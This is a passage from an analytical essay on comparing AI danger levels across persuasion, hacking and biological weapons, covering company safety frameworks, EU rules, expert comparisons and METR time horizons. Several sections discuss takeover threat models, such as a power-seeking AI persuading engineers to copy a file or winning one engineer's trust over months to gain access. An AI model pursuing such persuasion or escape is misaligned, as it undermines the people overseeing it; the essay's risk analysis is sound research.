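Researchers could also add the missing comparison groups. They could test human professionals on "Zero Energy", or have the AI write a protocol alone as an extra group in the planning trials. They could then compare AI with people, one model with another, and helped with unhelped people for each ability. They would still have to keep conditions the same across trials. Anthropic gave participants two days in its trial of Opus 4 and four days in its trial of Opus 4.5, and says that the extra time raised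 the internet-only group's average. A higher average in that group lowers the ratio even if the plans written with AI are no different.

These improvements take time, especially in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report on the Los Alamos pilot, notes that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. A newer model may replace the one being tested before the results appear.

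Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited time and money. Nobody can safely test a biological attack from start to finish, so researchers would still have to argue that results from separate steps fit together, which is the problem Reynolds describes. More trials also can't settle where the pass mark belongs if nobody can connect scores to real attacks. Anthropic says it is unclear what a passing score would be on a test of creative biology. Hacking researchers can get closer to real conditions by building larger and better-defended networks, but they can't test how a country would respond if an AI took over its power grid.

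Persuasion has no agreed end point. An intrusion ends in control of a system and a biological attack ends in illness and death, but successful persuasion might end in a vote, a gift, a copied file or a new law. Researchers could agree to count one of these, or to count only actions that require sacrifice and can't be undone, which would make persuasion studies easier to compare with each other. But no experiment can show that they chose the right measure, because that depends on whether an AI would need to persuade a majority of voters or a single engineer.

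## Shared danger levels in company policies and law

Several AI companies publish safety policies that grade dangerous abilities by level. OpenAI, for example, uses the labels High and Critical for both hacking and biological weapons. If each label meant the same thing in both cases, the labels would provide a common scale for comparing the two abilities without converting test scores.

### OpenAI's four-step scale

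OpenAI used to grade persuasion on the same scale as cybersecurity, autonomy, and CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy for testing models for catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023), rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of these four categories. A rating had the same consequences in every category. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below.

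| Level | Hacking | CBRN weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks | Helps existing experts make a known weapon | Matches typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | Develops valuable attacks on well-protected targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or lets people with basic training make a weapon | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
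| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone make a known one, or does the whole engineering job without people | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

The Critical definitions set very different standards for CBRN and persuasion. A model could reach Critical for CBRN by helping one expert develop one highly dangerous threat, but for persuasion it had to be able to convince almost anyone. A model that can talk one person in ten into acting against their interest falls far short of Critical for persuasion. But if it approaches 30 engineers who can all copy the same file, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. An AI seeking power might need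 only one engineer to give in, provided none of the others reported it first.

The lower levels didn't match either. To reach Medium for persuasion, a model had to write about as convincingly as an ordinary person. That is easier for a language model than making professional attackers substantially more productive, which was the requirement for Medium in hacking. In August 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else, which made persuasion look like the most advanced danger despite its easier threshold.

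Today's models are well past OpenAI's Medium level for persuasion, since they beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nobody knows whether they have reached High, the level of a country-wide change agent, because nobody has measured how many points such an agent shifts opinion in a 14-minute chat. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to revise them.

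### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025, has no Low or Medium level and no persuasion category. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described High as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as ability that could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

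OpenAI now grades an ability only if the danger it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Researchers can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
3. The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
4. The danger is new, in that nobody could do the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

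OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which one it fails. It also said that many of persuasion's risks need solutions from society as a whole, and that it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

The fifth criterion seems the most likely reason that OpenAI excluded persuasion, since a propaganda campaign takes time and its opponents can answer it. But in the same revision, OpenAI moved AI self-improvement out of the old autonomy category and gave it a graded category of its own, although faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself. OpenAI's reason was that self-improvement could lead to dangers that would be hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo. An AI that persuaded officials to put it in charge of something important could lead to the same kind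 of dangers, so OpenAI could have interpreted its criteria to include persuasion.

In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive." Mowshowitz pointed to the old Critical definition and argued that a need for action by society doesn't excuse the company from acting. Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's o3 model to evaluate the argument, and its answer recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research.

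In 2023, OpenAI counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as persuasion. Its 2025 framework removed the persuasion category but still mentions social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy" and deception under "Undermining Safeguards", two research categories with no High or Critical level. Deception and social engineering are closer to what a misaligned AI would need than political propaganda is, so the removal matters less for takeover than it first appears. Still, the framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must act.

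The best defence of the decision is that persuasion is hard to test before release. OpenAI argued a year later, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that monitoring after release is often a better response to influence operations than testing the model beforehand. Evidence from real campaigns supports this, because a chatbot's influence on voters depends heavily on whether they reply to it, which no laboratory test of the model can measure.

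*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, argues that small-scale biological, chemical and cyber misuse will probably happen first and attract attention, and that a company can then withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. This reasoning fits propaganda better than pandemics, because a single pathogen could do enormous damage before the company withdrew the model.

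Monitoring customers after release is a weaker defence against an AI acting for itself, because a misaligned model could try to persuade its developer's own engineers before then.

### What a model can do, and what would follow

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a level for harmful manipulation to its own policy. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had also developed new tests for it. The study by Akbulut and colleagues, which used invented investments and supplements, is part of this work, and Google DeepMind (2026) linked it to the new level.

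The table compares the current OpenAI levels with those in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which dates from April.

| Ability | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole engineering job without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
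| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Persuasion | No level | No level | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

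OpenAI's definitions mostly describe what a model can do, and the company lists the resulting harm separately, while Google DeepMind includes the harm in the definition. If governments learned to produce a vaccine against any new virus within a week, a model that could help an expert design such a virus would still meet OpenAI's Critical definition. But it might drop below Google DeepMind's level because the expected harm would be smaller.

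Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to a common scale, since all three definitions refer to expected harm. But none of them defines "severe" with a number, and the company's tests don't measure harm, so someone still has to judge whether a model that can persuade people to choose a fictional investment could cause a disaster. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

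The company recommends the same level of security for models that reach any of the three thresholds, but its reasons differ, so the shared level doesn't imply that the dangers are equal. For manipulation, it cites the slower pace of harm and society's ability to defend itself. For hacking, it expects automated defences to help. For biological weapons, it considers defences difficult to build, but doubts that the people who would gain most from such a model could steal it.

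Google DeepMind and OpenAI mean different things by "critical." Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for biological weapons concerns AI help for people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level.

Anthropic has taken a third approach. Its original policy used "AI Safety Levels" to name the safeguards that a dangerous ability would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The October 2024 version set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but Anthropic was still investigating hacking and considered persuasion too poorly understood to include.

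Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. The new policy has one category for help with known chemical or biological weapons given to people with basic technical training, and another for help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. These definitions combine the user's skill with the resulting harm. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the old safety levels only in an appendix. Its main text focuses on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

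### The first Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the assessments of experts. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

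OpenAI gave little weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the target flaw and instead used another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version from more recent flaws, on which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

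The strongest evidence came from tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a copy of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

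The definition requires "many" well-protected critical systems, and whether this is enough is a matter of judgement. Irregular's tests also revealed serious flaws in phones and cloud databases, but Astra failed against every fully hardened target. In another OpenAI test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software. It clearly would not have met the 2023 condition, which covered all software, but it might still have qualified by inventing new kinds of attack. AISI's later results on "Zero Energy" made the rating easier to defend.

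OpenAI rated the same model, Astra, only High for biological and chemical weapons, based on much less direct evidence. Astra passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, including the virology questions, where it scored 56% against a pass mark of 31%. One of the three passes depended on counting refusals as correct answers. OpenAI suspects two of the tests are now too easy, describes the High rating as a precaution, and says laboratory trials with people could still change it.

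OpenAI tested Astra for Critical biological ability with four harmless prediction tasks. In one, Astra had to predict which mutations would appear in a virus that infects bacteria. It missed the pass mark on all four. OpenAI says the pass marks for three of these tasks were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's lower rating for biology is therefore based on guesses about which test scores would be alarming, whereas its Critical rating for hacking is based on attacks it carried out.

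OpenAI requires protections during development for any model rated Critical, whether for biological or hacking capabilities. Both dangers would exceed the company's minimum for severe harm, but they wouldn't necessarily be equally serious. OpenAI says that a Critical biological threat could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences. For hacking, it warns of a catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems but doesn't estimate deaths, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws.

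OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the Critical rating, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The label doesn't show whether the company would be as willing to release a model with a Critical biological rating.

The definitions may soon change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the highest levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The company said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. A safety case for one training run could be more informative than a danger level, but it would be even harder to compare across abilities.

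### Four risks under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must decide how much risk they will accept from four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They do this by setting measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do.

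The Code requires companies to assess manipulation alongside the other dangers. Its definition of manipulation includes influence over important decision-makers as well as large populations, which makes it more relevant to takeover than a test on average voters. But each company sets its own tiers, and the Code does not require the second tier for manipulation to be equivalent to the second tier for hacking.

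OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code. It has three tiers each for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and the top two tiers for hacking and biology closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. It has no tiers for manipulation and only briefly describes the company's approach as exploratory. Its threshold for serious harm, taken from Californian law, is also much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the company now recognises manipulation as a systemic risk in the newer framework but leaves it ungraded in the older one.

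Following the Code doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is small. METR (2025) published a template for companies writing this kind of policy, but said it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### A persuasion level based on cost

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky proposed a dramatic gain in cost-effectiveness as a measurable tripwire for AI persuasion. Campaigns could measure this outside a laboratory as minds changed per dollar, a scale with a true zero and equal units.

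Karnofsky's measure could be applied to the estimates by Chen, Kalla and colleagues. If persuading a voter costs $100 by traditional methods and $48 to $75 with AI, then AI is about 1.3 to 2.1 times as cost-effective, which is a useful but modest improvement. If the tripwire were a tenfold improvement, the cost would have to fall to $10. The measure also includes the cost of reaching people, which was largely left out of OpenAI's 2023 scale because that scale focused on how cheaply a model could produce persuasive content.

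Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire, which is crossed when persuasion becomes cheaper, would be a poor measure of an AI's ability to win over one carefully chosen person. An AI that spent $1 million persuading the head of a company to give it more access would look very inefficient next to a political campaign, yet it might gain far more power. His biological tripwire describes a model that can coach an amateur all the way to a catastrophic weapon, which would make mass killing possible for more people.

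### Order without distance

Within a single ability, the levels give an order but not the distances between them, and moving up a level doesn't always take the same amount of time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical level for hacking as extremely high in 2025. OpenAI released its first model with a High rating for hacking in February 2026 and announced its first Critical one seven months later. In biology, the company was already preparing for High in June 2025, and 15 months later its best model was still below Critical. The labels don't show whether progress in biology was slower or the step from High to Critical is larger.

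Levels on two ordinal scales aren't comparable just because they share names. A category 4 hurricane can destroy a town, for example, while a magnitude 4 earthquake usually does little damage. Knowing that Critical hacking is more dangerous than High biology would require comparing the underlying dangers directly, which the companies' policies don't do.

The levels also don't show how close an AI is to being able to take over, partly because companies wrote most of them with human criminals and terrorists in mind. Google DeepMind classes all three abilities as misuse risks and has a separate level for models that might be able to evade oversight and undermine human control. An AI seeking power could gain more from hacking ability rated High than from biological ability rated Critical, even though High is the lower rating. A model rated Critical for biology might help a terrorist kill millions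 without being able to gain power for itself. OpenAI warns that a model rated High for hacking, if it could also act autonomously for long periods, might get past the safeguards the company relies on to control every other risk.

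## Comparison with human experts and with human working time

Each company sets its own boundary between the High and Critical levels. Human performance seems a less arbitrary standard, because people already persuade, hack and work in laboratories. Researchers can rank an AI against these people, or measure how long a person would take to do the same tasks.

### Ranking AI among people

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares AI with experts in both biology and hacking. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the experts, but by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher, which is a score of roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong,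 the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that.

These leads depend on how well the experts did. The experts scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions. A model that scored 60% in both subjects would be 58% ahead of the experts in biology but 25% ahead in chemistry.

For hacking, AISI instead estimates how much experience a person would need to solve each challenge. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By 2025 the best completed half of them, and one model had completed its first expert-level tasks. "Expert level" here is a judgement about who could solve the task, whereas in AISI's biology test it is a score that real people got.

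OpenAI once used percentiles to measure persuasive writing. Linch recounts that the company had its 2024 model GPT-4o write arguments like those on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Contractors rated the arguments, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human writers. In the University of Zurich's experiment on the forum itself, the AI reached the 98th percentile.

Equal gaps in percentile can reflect unequal gaps in skill. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, rising from the 50th percentile to the 78th takes about 0.8 standard deviations, and rising from there to the 98th takes another 1.3. A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. OpenAI's o3 was compared with specialists, while the AI in the Zurich experiment was compared with Reddit users, who need no expertise to post. This makes o3's result more impressive than its percentile suggests, even though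 it beat 94% of virologists and the Zurich AI ranked higher in its own group.

Linch's article for Forethought uses four tiers of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional, the human peak, and superhuman persuasion. Linch placed AI in autumn 2026 between the median human and the median professional, even though AI systems had beaten champion debaters. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, holding people's attention and inventing new ideologies, and gives more weight to AI's apparently small influence in the world than to laboratory results. The same models can therefore be superhuman at arguing with strangers by text and worse than an average professional at persuasion as a whole.

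### What beating the best people would mean

Even a perfect ranking against human experts wouldn't show how much power an AI could gain, because experts in different fields can achieve very different things. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was three times as good as professional canvassers at raising donations, but an AI could do that without being close to able to control a country. The best human hackers have broken into banks and government networks, so an AI better than all of them could do far more damage than a superhuman canvasser.

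The comparison can reverse if we choose different people. Some politicians have gained control of countries largely by persuading others to follow them, and no hacker has done so by hacking. Linch's examples of peak human ability include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. An AI that matched the most persuasive leaders in history might be close to the takeover threshold, while one that matched the best hackers might not be. This is uncertain because those leaders also had political parties, public offices and reputations, which an AI with the same skill would lack. In biology, experts have been able to make dangerous viruses for decades, but this ability has not brought them power.

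The word "superhuman" also doesn't indicate how much better than the best human an AI could be. No AI can be better than the best humans at noughts and crosses, because people can already play perfectly, but computers now play chess far better than any grandmaster. If evolution has already made people very good at persuasion, as the LessWrong reader suggested, an AI might surpass the best human and gain little by it. We have no such reason to think humans are near the limit of hacking ability.

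An AI can be dangerous without outperforming human experts. Ten thousand copies of an AI that hacks as well as an average professional could examine ten thousand programs at once. Copies would also help an AI persuader reach many voters, but they would be much less useful against a single engineer, who can only hold one conversation at a time. The engineer may also know someone more persuasive than the humans in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers to their audience, so the AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already trusts.

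### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposes measuring AI ability in human working time. It defines an AI's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that METR typically has about four people attempt each task. METR then averages the successful times using the geometric mean, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, METR had too few valid human attempts and used an expert's figure for the time.

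METR then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. One way to write it is

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the AI's time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the AI's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length adds one to log₂ t. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

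Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, roughly the average on METR's original tasks. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the right-hand side is −1.2 and the AI succeeds about 23% of the time. On a half-hour task it succeeds about 77% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never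 completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help much less than if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

The human professionals in METR's tests work without much background knowledge of each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, so a task that takes them two hours might take less time for somebody who already knows the software.

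### When longer isn't harder

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI. If an AI did equally well on tasks of every length, no length would mark the limit of its ability.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if β, the slope relating failure to task length, was below 0.25 for more than half the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

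Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. The horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. These figures are now old, but they show how much two abilities can differ when measured in the same unit.

It's less clear what such a gap means. METR noted that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined for one computer-use benchmark. A model that got better at clicking might therefore close much of the gap without becoming better at planning or reasoning, though METR doubted that clicking explained the poor results on a second benchmark.

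METR's time-horizon method failed on some benchmarks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If the trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR didn't treat this as a horizon, because a long video can come with an easy question. On a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate significantly with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although better-paid jobs should usually take longer. METR couldn't explain this.

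Later work on computer use found a loose link between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76.3% of the tasks that people rated hard were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that people rated easy, often because the agents had trouble seeing the screen and interacting with it.

Nguyen and Fithian found that even among METR's own software tasks, those taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hours of work form a ratio scale, but expressing an ability in hours doesn't guarantee that equal steps on that scale represent equal differences in ability.

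### Time horizons for hacking

Comparison with human working time works fairly well for hacking. Several groups have timed professionals on hacking challenges, given an AI the same challenges and checked whether it found the flags.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early attempt that gave models one try at tasks from five benchmarks. Peters later helped found Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which tested models on 291 tasks and recruited ten security professionals for comparison. The Decoder reports the results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI uses its own set of challenges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures for its broader, mostly software-based tasks.

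| Source | Models | Success rate | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best of mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Best of mid-2025 | 50% | Over an hour | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, mostly software | Best public models of November 2026 | 50% | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

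In mid-2025, Peters and AISI estimated time horizons for hacking that differed by a factor of ten or more, although both used the same unit and the same success rate. They used different tasks and tested the models under different conditions. A tenfold gap between hacking and some other ability could therefore easily come from the choice of tests.

AISI's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, that change raises the projected growth from eightfold to about 34-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI couldn't say by how much, because its longest task takes a person 12 hours and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more.

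The measured time horizon also depends on the token limit. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Anyone comparing hacking with another ability would have to decide which figure to treat as the model's horizon.

METR's 27-hour time horizon comes from new, harder tasks with answers that researchers can check. Its previous set couldn't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. The update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore may not apply to persuasion, where success is also hard to check.

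Estimates of individual horizons are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the usual difference between two people's working speeds would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each version of the analysis. A trend within one ability is therefore more trustworthy than a small gap between two abilities.

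### Does persuasion have a length?

A software task has a natural end, and a competent person will usually reach it. But the time it takes to persuade someone to support a tax depends on the listener as much as on the task. A friend might do in a minute what a stranger might not manage in a year. For some listeners no time can be given, because nobody could persuade them.

The experiments don't show how long persuasion takes. The persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study typically lasted 14 minutes because of how the researchers had set them up. METR's tasks don't help either, since METR says that none of them involves a conversation with a human over several turns.

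One could make a rough estimate of the AI's persuasion horizon using METR's shortcuts. For one benchmark, METR divided the human working time by the human success rate, and where it had only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6. The most successful human group in the persuasion experiments persuaded 34% of opponents, so dividing the working time of 14 minutes by 0.34 gives a "task length" of 41 minutes. The AI persuaded 48% of opponents, which would put its horizon at about 38 minutes. Using the least successful human group, which persuaded 24%, would put it at about 53 minutes.

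Neither figure means much. The 41 minutes is the average time needed to win over one opponent if the persuader can keep moving on to new people. It doesn't measure how long a particular opponent would take. The method also works only if persuasion that takes people longer is harder for AI, and these results can't show whether it is, because the conversations were all about the same length.

Mass persuasion would count as a short task by METR's measure. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could share them. By the same rule, persuading 10,000 voters in separate 14-minute conversations is a 14-minute task, however much it changes an election. Spending six months gaining one engineer's trust would be a long task, since each conversation builds on the last. That is closer to what an AI seeking power might do, but researchers could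 measure its length only by watching people attempt the same long deception several times.

### Does laboratory work?

Much of the time that laboratory work takes is spent waiting. Cells that have to grow overnight take as long for a professor as for a beginner, and the waiting requires no skill. A time horizon calculated from elapsed time would therefore count an easy step as a hard one. Counting only working time would fix this, but it would leave out the time lost to mistakes, because an error that takes a minute to make may go unnoticed until the cells die two weeks later.

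The written part of the work is easier to time. AISI says that a detailed laboratory protocol takes a human expert several hours to write and an AI seconds. METR's 2025 study listed ProtocolQA, a test about such protocols, among the benchmarks it might analyse next. But a time horizon based on ProtocolQA would describe planning, the part of biology that AI already does well.

In physical work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee, according to METR. Nguyen and Fithian see robotics as a promising field for this kind of measurement, but suspect that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty there. Picking up a wet glass, for example, takes a person a second but may be very hard for a machine.

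### Why the doubling times aren't comparable either

Research on ordinary jobs comes closest to testing the condition for this kind of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's answers to more than 12,000 examples of written work from across the American economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without changes.

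Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. In sales, making a task ten times as long would lower the success rate from about 63% to 58%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, the same increase would lower it from 63% to 36%. Converted into METR's units, β was about 0.05 for sales and 0.07 for the sciences, far below the 0.25 at which METR considers a horizon meaningless. The tasks left out long exchanges with other people and purely physical work, so the results don't establish whether time horizons would work for persuasion or laboratory work, but they give reason to doubt it.

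A low slope also distorts the doubling time. If an AI's log-odds of success, the left-hand side of METR's equation, rise by g each month, then

doubling time in months = β ÷ g

Suppose AI improves equally fast at hacking and sales, with g equal to 0.1 for both. The hacking horizon, with a β of 0.6, doubles every six months, while the sales horizon, with a β of 0.054, doubles about every 16 days. Sales ability would appear to be improving 11 times as fast, even though the odds of success rise at the same rate for both.

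Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but the failure rate took more than two years to halve. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Even if researchers could agree on how long persuasion takes, doubling times for persuasion and hacking would be comparable only if success rates fell with task length at a similar rate in both.

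### One underlying ability

Nguyen and Fithian took another approach, using METR's data to calculate a general ability score for each AI without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR may therefore have been measuring something like general skill at its tasks, with hours serving only as convenient labels.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Because the benchmarks don't need human working times, the index can draw on far more of them than METR can. But a score of 150 doesn't correspond to any amount of work, which makes the index harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian observe.

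Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims about the size of an improvement have no solid basis. Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually rank models correctly. That would be enough to tell which of two models is better overall, but not whether a model's hacking is more advanced than its persuasion.

People convert the index into hours, but the results are questionable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, but one this large makes the converted figures a poor guide to what an AI could do outside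 a test.

An index can reflect hacking and biological knowledge if it includes benchmarks for them, since a submitted flag or an answer about virology is either right or wrong. Laboratory skill and persuasion are much harder to include because researchers would have to repeat a trial with human participants for every model. Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, among the largest of their kind, covered only six models.

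Even a single index that included persuasion would predict persuasiveness well only if generally stronger models were also consistently more persuasive. But the same model's persuasiveness varies a lot with the subject and with how much researchers let it write. Hacking has a similar problem, since GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol almost disappeared on tests of evading detection. One index score per model can't capture these differences.

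## Expected deaths and dollars as a shared unit

People worry about persuasion, hacking and biological weapons because of the harm they could do. Rankings against experts and counts of working hours don't measure that harm, so the most developed proposal for a common scale keeps each ability in its own units and compares the expected damage in deaths or dollars.

### From ability to harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggested that companies and governments first decide how much risk they will accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level. Deaths and dollars can measure the risk from both hacking and biological weapons. Without a shared unit, a company that sets a separate limit for each ability may accept far more risk from one than from another without noticing.

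Other industries already set limits this way. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once per billion flight hours.

The usual formula is

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

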